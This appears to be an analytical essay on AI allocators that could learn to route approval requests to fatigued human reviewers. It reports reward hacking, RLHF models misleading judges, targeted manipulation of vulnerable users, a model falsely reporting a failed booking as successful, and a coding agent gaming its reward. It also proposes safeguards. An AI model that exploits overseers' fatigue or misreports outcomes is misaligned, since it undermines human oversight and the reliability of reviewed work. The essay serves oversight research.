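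These results support giving a tired person help with the hard parts of a job. However, the experimenters set the level of assistance in advance, so they did not test a system that responds to fatigue. They measured steering errors but did not use them to adjust the robot. The automatic control also never failed in a way that the less engaged students had to notice.

### Robots and schedulers that respond to fatigue

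Some laboratory robots adjust to the worker's condition. *Collaborative Robots Adapting Their Behavior Based on Workers’ Psychological States* (Morandini, Currò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 experiments with 331 people in total. In one, on plastic injection moulding, the robot redistributed the work and suggested rest breaks when the worker's heart rate and skin conductance indicated high stress or fatigue. In another, the robot changed its speed and the division of tasks during pick-and-place assembly.

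Adaptation had benefits in 21 of the 23 experiments, such as more efficient work or a lower mental load. But the experiments had about 14 participants on average, with only four in the smallest, and four of the experiments had no control group. Morandini and colleagues count fewer errors as one kind of improvement among several, including faster completion and greater comfort. A robot can therefore do well by these standards without anyone checking whether the worker it relieves still notices its faults.

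Scheduling programs that plan around fatigue are often tested without real workers. For example, Pelechano and colleagues list a 2025 allocator by Urrea that models fatigue and skill but was evaluated in a simulation of a single human-robot setting.

Xie, Herpson and colleagues, in *Man-Machine Teaming*, simulated a planner that divides 100 consecutive drone flights, each about 15 minutes long, between human and AI pilots. Each minute of flying adds to a pilot's workload, and the planner tries to cover every flight without taking anyone past 100 per cent of their capacity. On easy flights, a novice's workload rises by 1.5 percentage points a minute and reaches 90 per cent after four flights in a row. A fifth would exceed the limit, so the novice needs a break or a replacement.

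In this model, pilots below the limit complete every flight that matches their skill. The planner can't represent a pilot at 90 per cent who finishes the flight but overlooks something, so human errors never affect its score. The planner also depends heavily on how quickly pilots recover. Xie and colleagues tried four formulas for recovery during breaks, including one in which a break has no effect until it has lasted a certain time.

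They also describe an earlier scheduler, for an assembly cell shared by a person and a robot, that minimises cycle time subject to a ceiling on human fatigue. The ceiling rules out extreme exhaustion, but below it the scheduler minimises only time, so it will tire the person right up to the limit whenever that shortens the cycle.

### Who should trigger the change

A system that decides when to shift work can step in when people are too busy or absorbed to realise they need help, but it may surprise them or act on a misread heart rate. Workers who decide for themselves can consider things no sensor has picked up, such as a headache or an odd noise from the machine. But deciding whether to switch takes attention, which is scarce when help is most needed. Workers may also hand over too much control to supervise well. Gombolay and colleagues report that participants in earlier experiments preferred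 to let the robot do the scheduling, which left people least aware of the team's work.

*Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes a hybrid in which the system changes the level of automation by default and operators can override it. In a simulated robot-arm task, researchers compared the hybrid with fixed allocation, changes triggered only by the system and changes triggered only by operators, and found that the hybrid improved performance. Operators could override the system when they felt the need and had the time. But overloaded people have little time, and people who trust the machine too much may never feel the need, so the option to override gives the least protection to the people most likely to make a mistake.

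Gombolay and colleagues recommend leaving the main authority with people if they will probably have to step in, or if a poor human response would have serious consequences. Otherwise, they would let the robot schedule the work to save time. Their rule requires an estimate of how often the robot will fail, which is hardest to make for a new system.

A designer could also set stricter rules for handing work to a person than for taking it away. Taking a routine task from someone who was coping wastes a little of their skill, but giving control to someone who has lost track can cause an accident. The machine could therefore take over routine work automatically but, except in an emergency, warn the person before handing it back. It could also ask the person what the robot is doing, as the experimenters did on the Lego line, because clicking "accept" is poor evidence that someone is ready.

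A request for approval is also a handover, because the person becomes responsible for work the machine has been doing. If the system chooses when to request approval and approvals raise its score, it has an incentive to do so when the person has lost track of the work.

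## Choosing what the allocator is rewarded for

An allocator can use an estimate of when people make mistakes to avoid those mistakes or to exploit them. An example with invented numbers shows how the allocator's objective determines which it does, even when the estimate stays the same.

### Ten proposals, morning or evening

A machine produces ten proposals that need review. Five are faulty, but the machine can't identify them. The allocator can request the review in the morning, when the reviewer is fresh and catches 80 per cent of faults, or in the evening, when the same reviewer is tired and catches 30 per cent. The reviewer approves every sound proposal at either time.

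| Average result | Fresh reviewer | Tired reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved | 5 | 5 |
| Faults stopped | 4 | 1.5 |
| Faults let through | 1 | 3.5 |
| Total approvals | 6 | 8.5 |
| Total correct outcomes | 9 | 6.5 |

An allocator rewarded for approvals instead of correct outcomes will ask people for decisions in the evening, when they are tired, rather than in the morning, when they are alert. Zhang and colleagues rewarded FALCON for correct answers.

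Approvals and correct outcomes add up to 15 in both columns because each fault that gets through adds one approval and removes one correct outcome. No choice of timing can therefore improve both totals, and a better fatigue model makes an approval-maximising allocator more harmful. If the allocator had no fatigue model and picked the time at random, 2.25 faults would get through on average. With a perfect model, the number falls to 1 if the objective is correct outcomes and rises to 3.5 if it is approvals.

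The example depends on tired people continuing to approve sound work. If they became irritable or overcautious and rejected more than half of the sound proposals, there would be fewer approvals in the evening than in the morning. The radiologists who flagged more healthy cases in the late morning show that approvals don't always rise with hours worked. An allocator that maximises approvals will favour the time when people approve the most, which may not be when they are most tired.

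The example uses these catch rates only to keep the arithmetic easy. The testers Anthropic hired to work with its coding agent caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, a smaller share than the tired reviewer does in the example.

### Charging errors to whoever signs

Now suppose the organisation attributes each error to whoever made the final decision. If the machine acts on all ten proposals alone, five errors go on the allocator's record. If a person signs them first, any errors go on that person's record instead, whether the person was fresh or tired. The allocator will therefore send everything for signature, and the timing will make no difference to its record.

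A small bonus for approvals would end that indifference and move the requests to the evening. Sending everything for signature also adds work that could tire a fresh reviewer by lunchtime.

Cursor's programming agent, Composer, learned something similar in real use, where the company trains it on users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL* reports that part of the reward came from the edits the agent made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate would have fallen steeply if the developers had not noticed and changed the reward. Asking a clarifying question differs from requesting a signature, and the report doesn't show users missing any faults. But the case shows that training can teach a system to avoid penalties by returning the risky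 part of a job to a person.

By 2016 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had named the human side of this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technical system and its makers. Elish developed the idea from cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

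The allocator chose the hour at which the evening reviewer in the example saw the five faulty proposals, and it may also have chosen how many proposals arrived and how they looked. The reviewer could in principle have rejected all five, so an investigator who reads only the signatures will conclude that the reviewer was careless. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar imbalance with AI agents. Product notices and official guidelines tell users to audit, review and double-check, but the tools they need to do this well barely exist.

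Holding a signer responsible can still be fair if they were rested, had enough time and information, and approved the faults anyway. Elish's argument applies to the extent that the system deprived them of rest, time or information.

Misplaced blame also keeps the problem going. If the organisation records the 3.5 missed faults as reviewer error, it may retrain or replace the reviewer, but the allocator will still send the same requests at the same hour. The missed faults don't lower the allocator's score, so nothing in its training discourages it from sending requests at that hour.

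### Conditions for drift

An allocator can drift towards exploitation without anyone choosing the evening, if four conditions hold:

- Its inputs contain information about the person's state.
- It controls the timing, volume or presentation of requests.
- Its reward rises when faults pass unnoticed.
- Developers optimise it on that reward.

Optimisation can be manual as well as automatic. A team that tries two schedules for a month and keeps the one with more approvals is also optimising for approvals, though more slowly than automatic training would.

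The reward condition separates harmful allocators from protective ones, because both need to estimate people's state and control their work. Without information about individuals, an allocator can still learn what works on the average person, such as longer queues or shorter summaries, but it can't identify when a particular reviewer is weakest. An allocator that nobody optimises won't drift, although a bad fixed rule can do just as much damage.

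### Learning fatigue without a fatigue variable

Removing the word "fatigue" from the system's inputs does not resolve the concern about a person's state, because other inputs carry much of the same information.

Suppose the allocator records only the hour of each request and whether the reviewer approved it. In the example, the approval rate is 60 per cent in the morning and 85 per cent in the evening. By the usual statistical standards, about 50 requests at each time are enough to detect this difference. The allocator can then favour the evening without any representation of why reviewers approve more requests then.

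The difference is this obvious because half of the proposals are faulty. If only 3 per cent were, the same two catch rates would give approval rates of 97.6 and 99.1 per cent, and detecting the difference would take about 1,100 requests at each of the two times. A better machine therefore has less to gain from tired reviewers and takes longer to learn that they approve more. That delay is negligible for a widely used product such as Tab, Cursor's tool for suggesting code as people type, which handles more than 400 million requests a day.

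The speed of a person's answers could be more informative than the time of day. Suppose a tired reviewer gives 70 per cent of their answers within five seconds, and a fresh one 20 per cent. If the reviewer is equally likely to be in either state, one quick answer raises the probability of tiredness to 78 per cent, and a second raises it to 92 per cent. A trained system only has to learn that approvals tend to follow quick answers, not do this calculation.

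Coding tools already use recent behaviour in this way. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes an early filter in Copilot, GitHub's code-suggestion tool. An outside programmer analysed the filter in 2022. It combined 11 features, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, into a score, and showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. Jackson and his co-authors don't know what the score measured, but their best guess is the chance that the user would accept the suggestion.

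Whether a person accepts a suggestion can depend heavily on their state. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used data from 21 programmers who had reviewed their own sessions and labelled what they were doing at each point, choosing from twelve states. A model that predicted acceptance from the code and the suggestion was right 61.9 per cent of the time. Adding the programmer's state raised this to 83.6 per cent. The states were activities, such as thinking or checking a suggestion, and did not include tiredness. The programmers labelled them afterwards, so a live system would have to infer them.

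Cursor's Tab model learned when to make suggestions without a separate model of the user. In a simplified version of its reward, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one the user rejects, and gets nothing for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. Jackson and his co-authors presume it forms some internal estimate of p, but they leave that to training.

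The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 per cent larger share of them. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had far fewer bad ones to dismiss. These results suggest that an objective based on acceptance can save people's attention when it mostly removes suggestions users would have dismissed.

The same formula could also favour showing weak suggestions only to tired programmers. If a fresh programmer would accept a weak suggestion 20 per cent of the time and a tired programmer 40 per cent, showing it earns an average of −0.05 with the fresh programmer and 0.15 with the tired one. Nobody has reported that Tab does this, and its real reward is more complicated. Its users are writing their own programs, so they have more reason to check a suggestion than someone who signs off a stranger's work.

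Counting the user's time instead of acceptances doesn't remove the problem. Mozannar and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a suggestion wastes time if its chance of acceptance is below

P* = (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance)

Suppose writing the code takes 60 seconds, editing an accepted suggestion takes 20, and there is no wait for the suggestion. If the programmer spends 10 seconds checking it, P* is 25 per cent. If a tired programmer glances at it for only 2 seconds, P* drops to 5 per cent, and the formula allows far more suggestions. The formula measures only time, so it doesn't count faults that nobody notices. Mozannar and colleagues could not predict checking time well enough to use the full formula, so their method relies on the chance of acceptance. They warn that rewarding acceptance when choosing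 between suggestions can lower the quality of the suggestions, because it can favour fragments over complete pieces of code.

### The oversight feedback loop

The allocator described so far finds and uses the state a person is already in. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which training on tired people's approvals also makes that state worse, because the agent comes to describe its work in ways that give people fewer reasons to stop and think.

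Suppose one round of this makes the ten proposals easier to skim but no better, so that even a fresh reviewer catches only 60 per cent of faults instead of 80. Approvals rise from six to seven, and two faults get through instead of one. The developers see a higher approval rate and might reasonably respond by sending each reviewer more proposals, which would also tire the reviewers.

Researchers call this pattern reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy while doing worse on the objective it stands for. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the example of answers that look sourced but aren't. The difference shows only when somebody checks, and the paper points out that training on human preferences skips this laborious step. Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to the overseer, who can become the exploitable part of the reward. An agent that can predict what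 the overseer won't inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing to hide problems.

Each step in the loop is plausible, but nobody has measured the whole loop. The training step may be the weakest, because approvals from tired people can shape an agent only if developers train on them or use them to choose between versions. Developers increasingly train on feedback from other AI models. Mitchell and colleagues regard that shift as a further loss of human correction, but it would also keep many careless approvals out of the training data, which could break the loop.

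Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. People may instead adapt by checking less, as the many Claude Code users who switched off permission prompts have done.

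### Evidence from models trained on human feedback

The closest experimental evidence comes from language models, because developers often train them on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they usually build a reward model that predicts how people would rate an answer, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model rates highly.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this raises approval without improving the work. They recruited 35 people to judge answers about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes per program. The table shows their results converted into catch rates, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

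| Task and training reward | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training | Rise in approvals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward built for this task | 59% | 35% | 6.0 |
| Questions, general reward | 53% | 30% | 9.4 |
| Programs | 70% | 52% | 14.3 |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so most of the extra approvals went to wrong answers. Fatigue doesn't explain this. People used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds, up from 540).

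Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answers were correct. Accuracy then improved, and missed errors rose much less. This matches the ten-proposal example, in which rewarding correct outcomes instead of approvals reverses the allocator's choice.

Later work casts doubt on how well the experiment represents ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the experiment's code. In the question task, the software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passages. Under those conditions, a model can't learn to answer correctly and the reward model can't check its answers, so training can only make the answers sound more correct.

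The critics repaired one of the three set-ups, the one with questions and a general reward, and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the reward hacking did not return. The shortened passages therefore explain why the model failed to improve, but may not fully explain the reward hacking. The critics did not repeat the tests with human judges. They found milder versions of the problem in the programming task, where the software cut off roughly a third of the prompts, but did not rerun that training.

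A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that developers with limited computing power often shorten inputs, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read it.

The criticism is convincing for normal RLHF, since a competent developer would try to give both models the information they need. But the flawed version is closer to the situation of a tired reviewer, who may sign a report without opening the scan and so judge the argument without the evidence. The original results are therefore weak evidence about standard training and somewhat better evidence about what happens when the judge can't or doesn't check. In either case, the training changed what the model wrote but gave it no control over who reviewed the work or when, which is what an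 allocator controls.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn to single people out by training small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, only 2 per cent of the users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to behave badly with those users and appropriately with nearly everyone else.

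The model recognised vulnerable users from background details in the conversation. In the main test, these details suggested that the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when they didn't mention gullibility. This supports the claim that a system needs no explicit variable for human weakness, as long as another input correlates with that weakness. In another set of conversations, the simulated user could not see that a booking had failed, and training led the model to report that the booking had succeeded.

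Williams and colleagues explain why users are easier to target than the paid annotators who rate answers for AI companies. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. An allocator can target individuals more easily, because it has to know who will receive each request in order to send it.

The experiment still differs greatly from task allocation, because other language models played the users and the harm came from what the trained model told them. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two, which they attributed to unstable training. Their experiment therefore gives no evidence that a system would learn to wear someone out in the morning to gain approvals in the afternoon. An allocator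 trained on whole shifts, as FALCON was on simulated sessions, would be better able to learn this.

A similar effect reached the public in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it markedly more flattering and more likely to endorse users' doubts and impulses. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

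The update scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the evaluation scores and user results. This is strong evidence that optimising for a plausible proxy can make a widely used product worse while its measured results improve. However, the case involved users who enjoyed what they were reading rather than reviewers who missed a fault, and the model did not decide when to ask for a rating.

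### Uber's queued fares

Ride-hailing companies use software to control when drivers are offered their next job. In April 2017, the New York Times reporter Noam Scheiber described how Uber encouraged drivers to stay on the road. *Uber Is Using Psychological Tricks to Influence Its Drivers* (Shen, 2017) reports that the company employed hundreds of social scientists and data scientists to experiment with such methods.

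One of Uber's techniques relied on inertia. Hot Air's *How Uber uses psychological tricks to push its drivers' buttons* (2017) quotes a Times passage that describes an algorithm sending drivers their next fare early and compares it to Netflix automatically loading the next programme. Kelly, in *7 Revelations on How Uber Nudges Its Drivers*, calls the result an endless stream of jobs. A gap between fares is a natural moment for a driver to decide whether to go home, and a queue of fares removes it. When drivers tried to log off, the app might tell them they were close to an earnings target.

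Queued fares can also help drivers by reducing unpaid waiting. Not everyone accepted the Times's interpretation. The title of Manne's (2017) critical commentary, *How Uber uses innovative management tactics to incentivize its drivers*, presents the "psychological tricks" as management. But the Times also reported that the methods sometimes led people to work at hours and in places that were less lucrative for them, which is harder to defend as a service to drivers. All of these accounts rely on the same newspaper investigation, so they count as one source.

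In this case, a working dispatch system used timing to exploit a predictable human tendency. People designed the feature deliberately, so it isn't an example of drift. The drivers also weren't checking a machine's work. Inertia affected how long they drove, and the company did not gain from faults they failed to notice.

### Will firms correct the objective themselves?

A firm that pays for its errors has a good reason not to collect worthless approvals. If an approval given in the evening leads to a lawsuit, the argument goes, managers will see that the allocator's objective is wrong and change it.

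The ten-proposal example shows how large the cost has to be. Let q be the chance that someone discovers a missed fault and charges it to the allocator, and let L be the penalty, measured in approvals. The allocator's score is then

approvals − qL × (faults let through)

The score is 6 − qL with the fresh reviewer and 8.5 − 3.5qL with the tired one, so the fresh reviewer gives the better score only if qL is more than 1. If people trace one missed fault in ten back to the allocator, the penalty L has to exceed the value of 10 approvals. If they trace one in a hundred, it has to exceed the value of 100. The share of faulty proposals doesn't change this threshold, since each missed fault adds one approval.

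The objection holds when errors are easy to see, come to light quickly and harm the people who set the objective. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update on April 28, 2025, three days after completing the release, because the behaviour was obvious once many people were using it. Cursor caught a second fault in Composer's reward. It had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing one when it was likely to fail. Cursor then started counting invalid commands as failures.

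Jackson and colleagues conclude from Composer that a system that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users trying to get work done will notice and complain, so each attempt works like a bug report. Cursor also tracks whether the agent's edits stay in the user's code, which is a better sign of quality than a click at the time. This approach works well for failures that users can see, but a reviewer's lapse produces no complaint, because the person who might have complained has just approved the work.

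A firm can also bear the full cost of its errors without the allocator's score reflecting it. The legal department may pay for a mistake while the operations team keeps measuring approvals. If a vendor supplies the allocator, the customer may bear the loss while the vendor advertises the approval rate. When the error is recorded as the reviewer's, q is close to zero however expensive the error was.

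Delay weakens the correction further. The English screening researchers followed women for three years to find the cancers that readers had missed. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours. If developers updated an allocator that often, it could go through more than 5,000 rounds of training on a mistaken approval before anyone discovered the mistake.

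## Adding safeguards to the objective

An allocator gains from a tired reviewer only if its score rises when the reviewer misses a fault. Changing the score so that missed faults don't raise it removes that gain directly. A designer who can't change the score enough can instead limit how the allocator uses its estimates of people, but these limits leave more gaps.

### Scoring checked outcomes

In the ten-proposal example, an allocator that earns a point for each correct outcome sends its requests in the morning. Outside a simulation, someone has to find out which outcomes were correct, and it can't be the reviewer whose approval is in doubt. A second expert could judge a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision, or the organisation could wait for a later result, such as a confirmed diagnosis. Mitchell and colleagues similarly say that developers who train on people's preferences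 should audit approvals against independent measures of oversight quality.

The checks don't have to catch every fault. If checkers find a share d of the faults that got through and count the rest as correct, the score is 10 − d in the morning and 10 − 3.5d in the evening. The morning score is higher for any d above zero, although its lead shrinks from 2.5 points when checkers find every fault to 0.5 when they find only a fifth.

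The checkers must look at rejections as well as approvals, so that the allocator gets credit when a reviewer stops a fault. Without that credit, the score is 6 − d in the morning and 8.5 − 3.5d in the evening, so the evening scores higher unless checkers find every fault. The checkers' alertness also matters. If they find 80 per cent of the morning's missed faults but less than 23 per cent of the evening's, the evening again scores higher. The allocator should therefore have no control over when the checkers work.

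The main difficulty is the expert time needed to check cases. When half of the proposals are faulty, about 40 checked cases at each time of day are enough to show that mornings give better results. When 3 per cent are faulty, about 920 are needed at each time. At ten minutes per check, that is roughly 300 hours of work in total, while the approval log takes almost none.

### Setting a penalty for missed faults

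An organisation that can't check enough outcomes may keep approvals in the objective and subtract a penalty for each missed fault that comes to light. Let S be the number of sound proposals the reviewer approves, F the number of faults let through, and P the penalty, measured in approvals. If people eventually discover every missed fault, then:

- approvals = S + F
- score = S + F − PF = S + (1 − P)F

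The reviewer approves all five sound proposals at either time, so only F depends on the timing. Each extra missed fault raises the score if P is below 1 and leaves it unchanged if P is exactly 1, so the penalty P has to exceed 1, the value of one approval.

If people discover only a fraction m of the missed faults, the expected penalty for each one is mP:

score = S + (1 − mP)F

The score now falls as F rises only if the penalty P is greater than 1/m. If people find a fifth of the missed faults, the penalty must be worth more than five approvals.

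| Penalty, with a fifth of missed faults found | Morning score | Evening score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 approvals | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 5 approvals | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 approvals | 4.8 | 4.3 |

A firm had no reason to correct the objective until its own losses passed the same threshold. A designer can choose a larger penalty, but needs an estimate of m to know how large. A thorough audit of a small random sample can provide this estimate. If the audit finds ten missed faults and the usual complaints and reports had revealed two of them, m is about 0.2, though ten faults give only a rough figure.

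Using a single value of m can also be misleading. Suppose people find a fifth of the faults missed in the morning but only a tenth of those missed in the evening, perhaps because fewer colleagues are around to notice the consequences. The penalty then has to exceed about 17 approvals. If people find less than about 6 per cent of the faults missed in the evening, no penalty is large enough. An allocator that learns from this score can improve it by sending faults where people are less likely to discover that they were missed.

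Setting a huge penalty to be safe can block sound proposals. With m at 0.2 for both times, a penalty above 30 approvals makes even the morning score negative. An allocator that can hold proposals back would then score highest by submitting nothing, and the organisation would lose the five sound proposals.

### Charging errors to both the system and the signer

A penalty has no effect on the allocator if the organisation records the error only against the person who signed. Splitting the penalty equally between them is better but still weakens its effect. If a fifth of missed faults are found, the full penalty would have to exceed the value of ten approvals instead of five, because only half of it counts against the allocator.

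The organisation can instead enter the whole error on both records. The two entries don't have to add up to one error, because the records measure different things. The allocator's record shows how many faults got through under the conditions it chose, while the signer's should show whether a person with enough rest, time and information would have caught the fault. To judge that, an investigator needs to know the time of day, how many reviews the signer had done since their last break, how long they had for this one, and whether they or the system chose when to do it.

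Penalising reviewers for their mistakes can make them more careful, but it can also make rejection their safest choice. A reviewer who loses four times as much from missing a fault as from stopping a sound proposal should reject anything with more than a 20 per cent chance of being faulty. In the example, 17 per cent of the proposals approved in the morning are faulty, compared with 41 per cent in the evening. A tired reviewer who knew this would do best to reject every proposal, including the sound ones.

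The form of the incentive also matters. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an image-classification experiment with 180 participants in which dynamic incentives reduced overreliance on AI advice and improved the joint performance of people and AI. Static incentives encouraged strategic behaviour that undermined their purpose. According to the paper, the results may differ in work that takes more effort or has higher stakes.

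Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating roles so that nobody who reviews an output benefits from its approval, and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A reviewer with a daily approval target has the same faulty objective as the allocator, and penalizing both for errors would only partly offset it.

### What a fatigue estimate may trigger

In the ten-proposal example, a better fatigue estimate does harm only by helping the allocator find the tired reviewer. This suggests a rule for designers. An estimate of fatigue may trigger a rest, a delay or a second reviewer, but it may not raise the chance that a risky case goes to a tired person. If p(x, f) is the chance that the allocator sends risky case x to a person with estimated fatigue f, then:

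p(x, f₂) ≤ p(x, f₁) whenever f₂ > f₁

The rule comes from the example, not from an experiment with reviewers, but methods exist for building such a rule into a trained model. Wang and Gupta (2020) applied them to fairness in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, training models on about 19,000 law students' records to predict from grades and admission-test scores who would pass the bar exam. An ordinary neural network sometimes gave a student a lower score for having better grades. A different kind of model was right 94.97 per cent of the time on new data with constraints that prevented this, and 94.89 per cent without them.

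The constraint may reduce performance more in an allocator, since it would lower the score of any system that was gaining from tired people. It also applies only when the other inputs stay the same, so an allocator with the time of day as a separate input could satisfy the constraint on estimated fatigue and still send risky cases at the end of the shift. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the constraint to every input that tracks fatigue or combine those inputs into one estimate.

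Even a model that obeys the rule for each case can give tired people a larger share of the risky cases overall. Suppose it sends routine risky cases to a person 50 per cent of the time if the person is fresh and 40 per cent if they are tired. For complex risky cases, the figures are 90 and 80 per cent. If nine in ten risky morning cases are routine and nine in ten risky evening cases are complex, a fresh person in the morning gets 54 per cent of the risky cases and a tired person in the evening gets 76 per cent. Wang and Gupta point out the same statistical problem, known as Simpson's paradox. The organisation therefore also has to check the totals and bring in more people when hard cases arrive late.

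Cases that require human review need a second rule, because an allocator could satisfy the first by leaving people out. For example, the HAAS rule that hands all work to the machine at extreme fatigue would satisfy the first rule. The second rule should allow the allocator only to wait or to find someone else.

Trust estimates need similar limits. HAAS, by Pelechano and colleagues, effectively penalizes assigning machine-led work, including work that a person supervises, when the worker's trust in the machine is low. The penalty on supervised work therefore shrinks as trust grows. This makes sense if trust only makes cooperation smoother, but real reviewers who trust a machine more may also check it less.

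Mitchell and colleagues suggest intervening based on a reviewer's performance instead of estimated fatigue. An employer can plant seeded faults (known, harmless errors, which they call "canaries") in the machine's output and give a reviewer who misses one a break, a change of task or retraining. They also propose asking reviewers questions at important moments, such as what evidence would change their minds. Early evidence suggests that people dislike tools that reduce overreliance, so a company that measures user satisfaction may be tempted to remove these tools.

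### Cases that can't wait

When a case arrives in the evening and needs an immediate answer, adding a second tired reviewer helps less than one might expect. If each tired reviewer independently catches 30 per cent of faults, two together catch 51 per cent, and it takes five to beat one fresh reviewer who catches 80 per cent. The tired reviewers would catch fewer faults together if the same convincing explanation misled them all.

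In the example, half of the proposals are faulty, and a fresh reviewer catches 50 percentage points more of the faults than a tired one, so waiting until morning prevents an average of one missed fault for every four proposals. Waiting is worthwhile if a missed fault does more than four times as much harm as delaying one proposal. If only 3 per cent of proposals were faulty, a missed fault would have to do more than about 67 times as much harm as the delay.

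The exception for urgent cases could easily become the usual way to send work to a tired reviewer. To prevent this, the organisation should define urgency by the facts of the case and decide whether a case is urgent before the allocator uses the human-state model. It can also treat the evening decision as provisional. A hospital might start the treatment that can't wait and have a rested radiologist reread the scan in the morning. If the allocator is rewarded for the evening approval only after the second reading confirms it, labelling a case urgent won't bring a quick reward.

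### Tracing the gain through a causal diagram

Rules about inputs are hard to complete because so many inputs carry information about fatigue. Another approach is to trace how the allocator's choice affects its score. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, do this with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to connect a decision, its effects and the resulting score. For an allocator that chooses when to request approval, the central path is:

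hour of the request → reviewer's fatigue during the review → approval → score

Another arrow leads to the approval from the soundness of the proposal, which the hour does not affect.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over something if influencing it is a way to change the score. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive only for things on a path of arrows from the decision to the score. The reviewer's fatigue is on such a path, but this allocator has nothing to gain by trying to influence the proposal's soundness, which is not.

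They distinguish this from a response incentive, which exists when the best decision depends on some fact about the world. An allocator has one if it does best by reading today's fatigue estimate and choosing the hour accordingly. Withholding information about fatigue, including indirect clues, removes that incentive. The timing problem remains, because an allocator can learn to send every request in the evening without any information about today's reviewer.

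*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a score that leaves out any effect an AI's action has through "delicate" parts of the world. A part is delicate if it is hard to specify how it should be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. The method calculates the score as if the delicate part were in the state it would have been in after some default action, while everything else responds to the actual choice.

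Here, fatigue during the review is the delicate part and a morning request is the default. The calculation for an evening request uses the fresh reviewer's 80 per cent catch rate instead of the tired reviewer's 30 per cent, so it predicts six approvals instead of 8.5. A morning request also gives six, so waiting no longer raises the total. Because the two times tie, the designer still needs a penalty or a rule to settle the timing.

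Everitt and colleagues describe a related remedy for systems that recommend posts. The designer rewards the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than actual clicks. Here, the designer could similarly score a proposal by whether a rested reviewer would probably approve it. The prediction model has to learn from rested reviewers' decisions, because including tired people's approvals in its data would again reward the system for exploiting fatigue. The model would also repeat whatever mistakes rested reviewers make.

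The result depends on what the designer treats as delicate. If the delicate part is the reviewer's usual pattern of fatigue through the day, choosing an hour doesn't change it, and the evening scores 8.5 again. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate a similar limit with a simulated agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to collect a reward of 10, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round for a reward of 1. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the second agent takes the short path. An allocator with a path-specific objective would likewise gain nothing by wearing a reviewer out but could still use tiredness it had not caused.

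Path-specific objectives can also remove useful planning. If FALCON's score left out the effect of each deferral on the expert's later accuracy, FALCON would stop saving the expert for hard cases and act like the short-sighted allocator in the earlier example. A designer who can score correct outcomes should probably do so and let the allocator plan around fatigue.

*MONA* (2025) instead limits how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. It proves that the agent has a control incentive over the state its current action produces but not over later states, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates an incentive over all of them. An allocator trained this way would gain nothing from exhausting a reviewer in the morning to win approvals in the afternoon, but it could still gain by making its current request when the reviewer is tired.

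All of this depends on a correct diagram. A missing arrow, such as one from the number of requests to fatigue, can hide an incentive. The diagram also doesn't show how strong any incentive is. A path-specific objective needs an estimate of how tired the reviewer would have been after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone can't establish these effects over several steps, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

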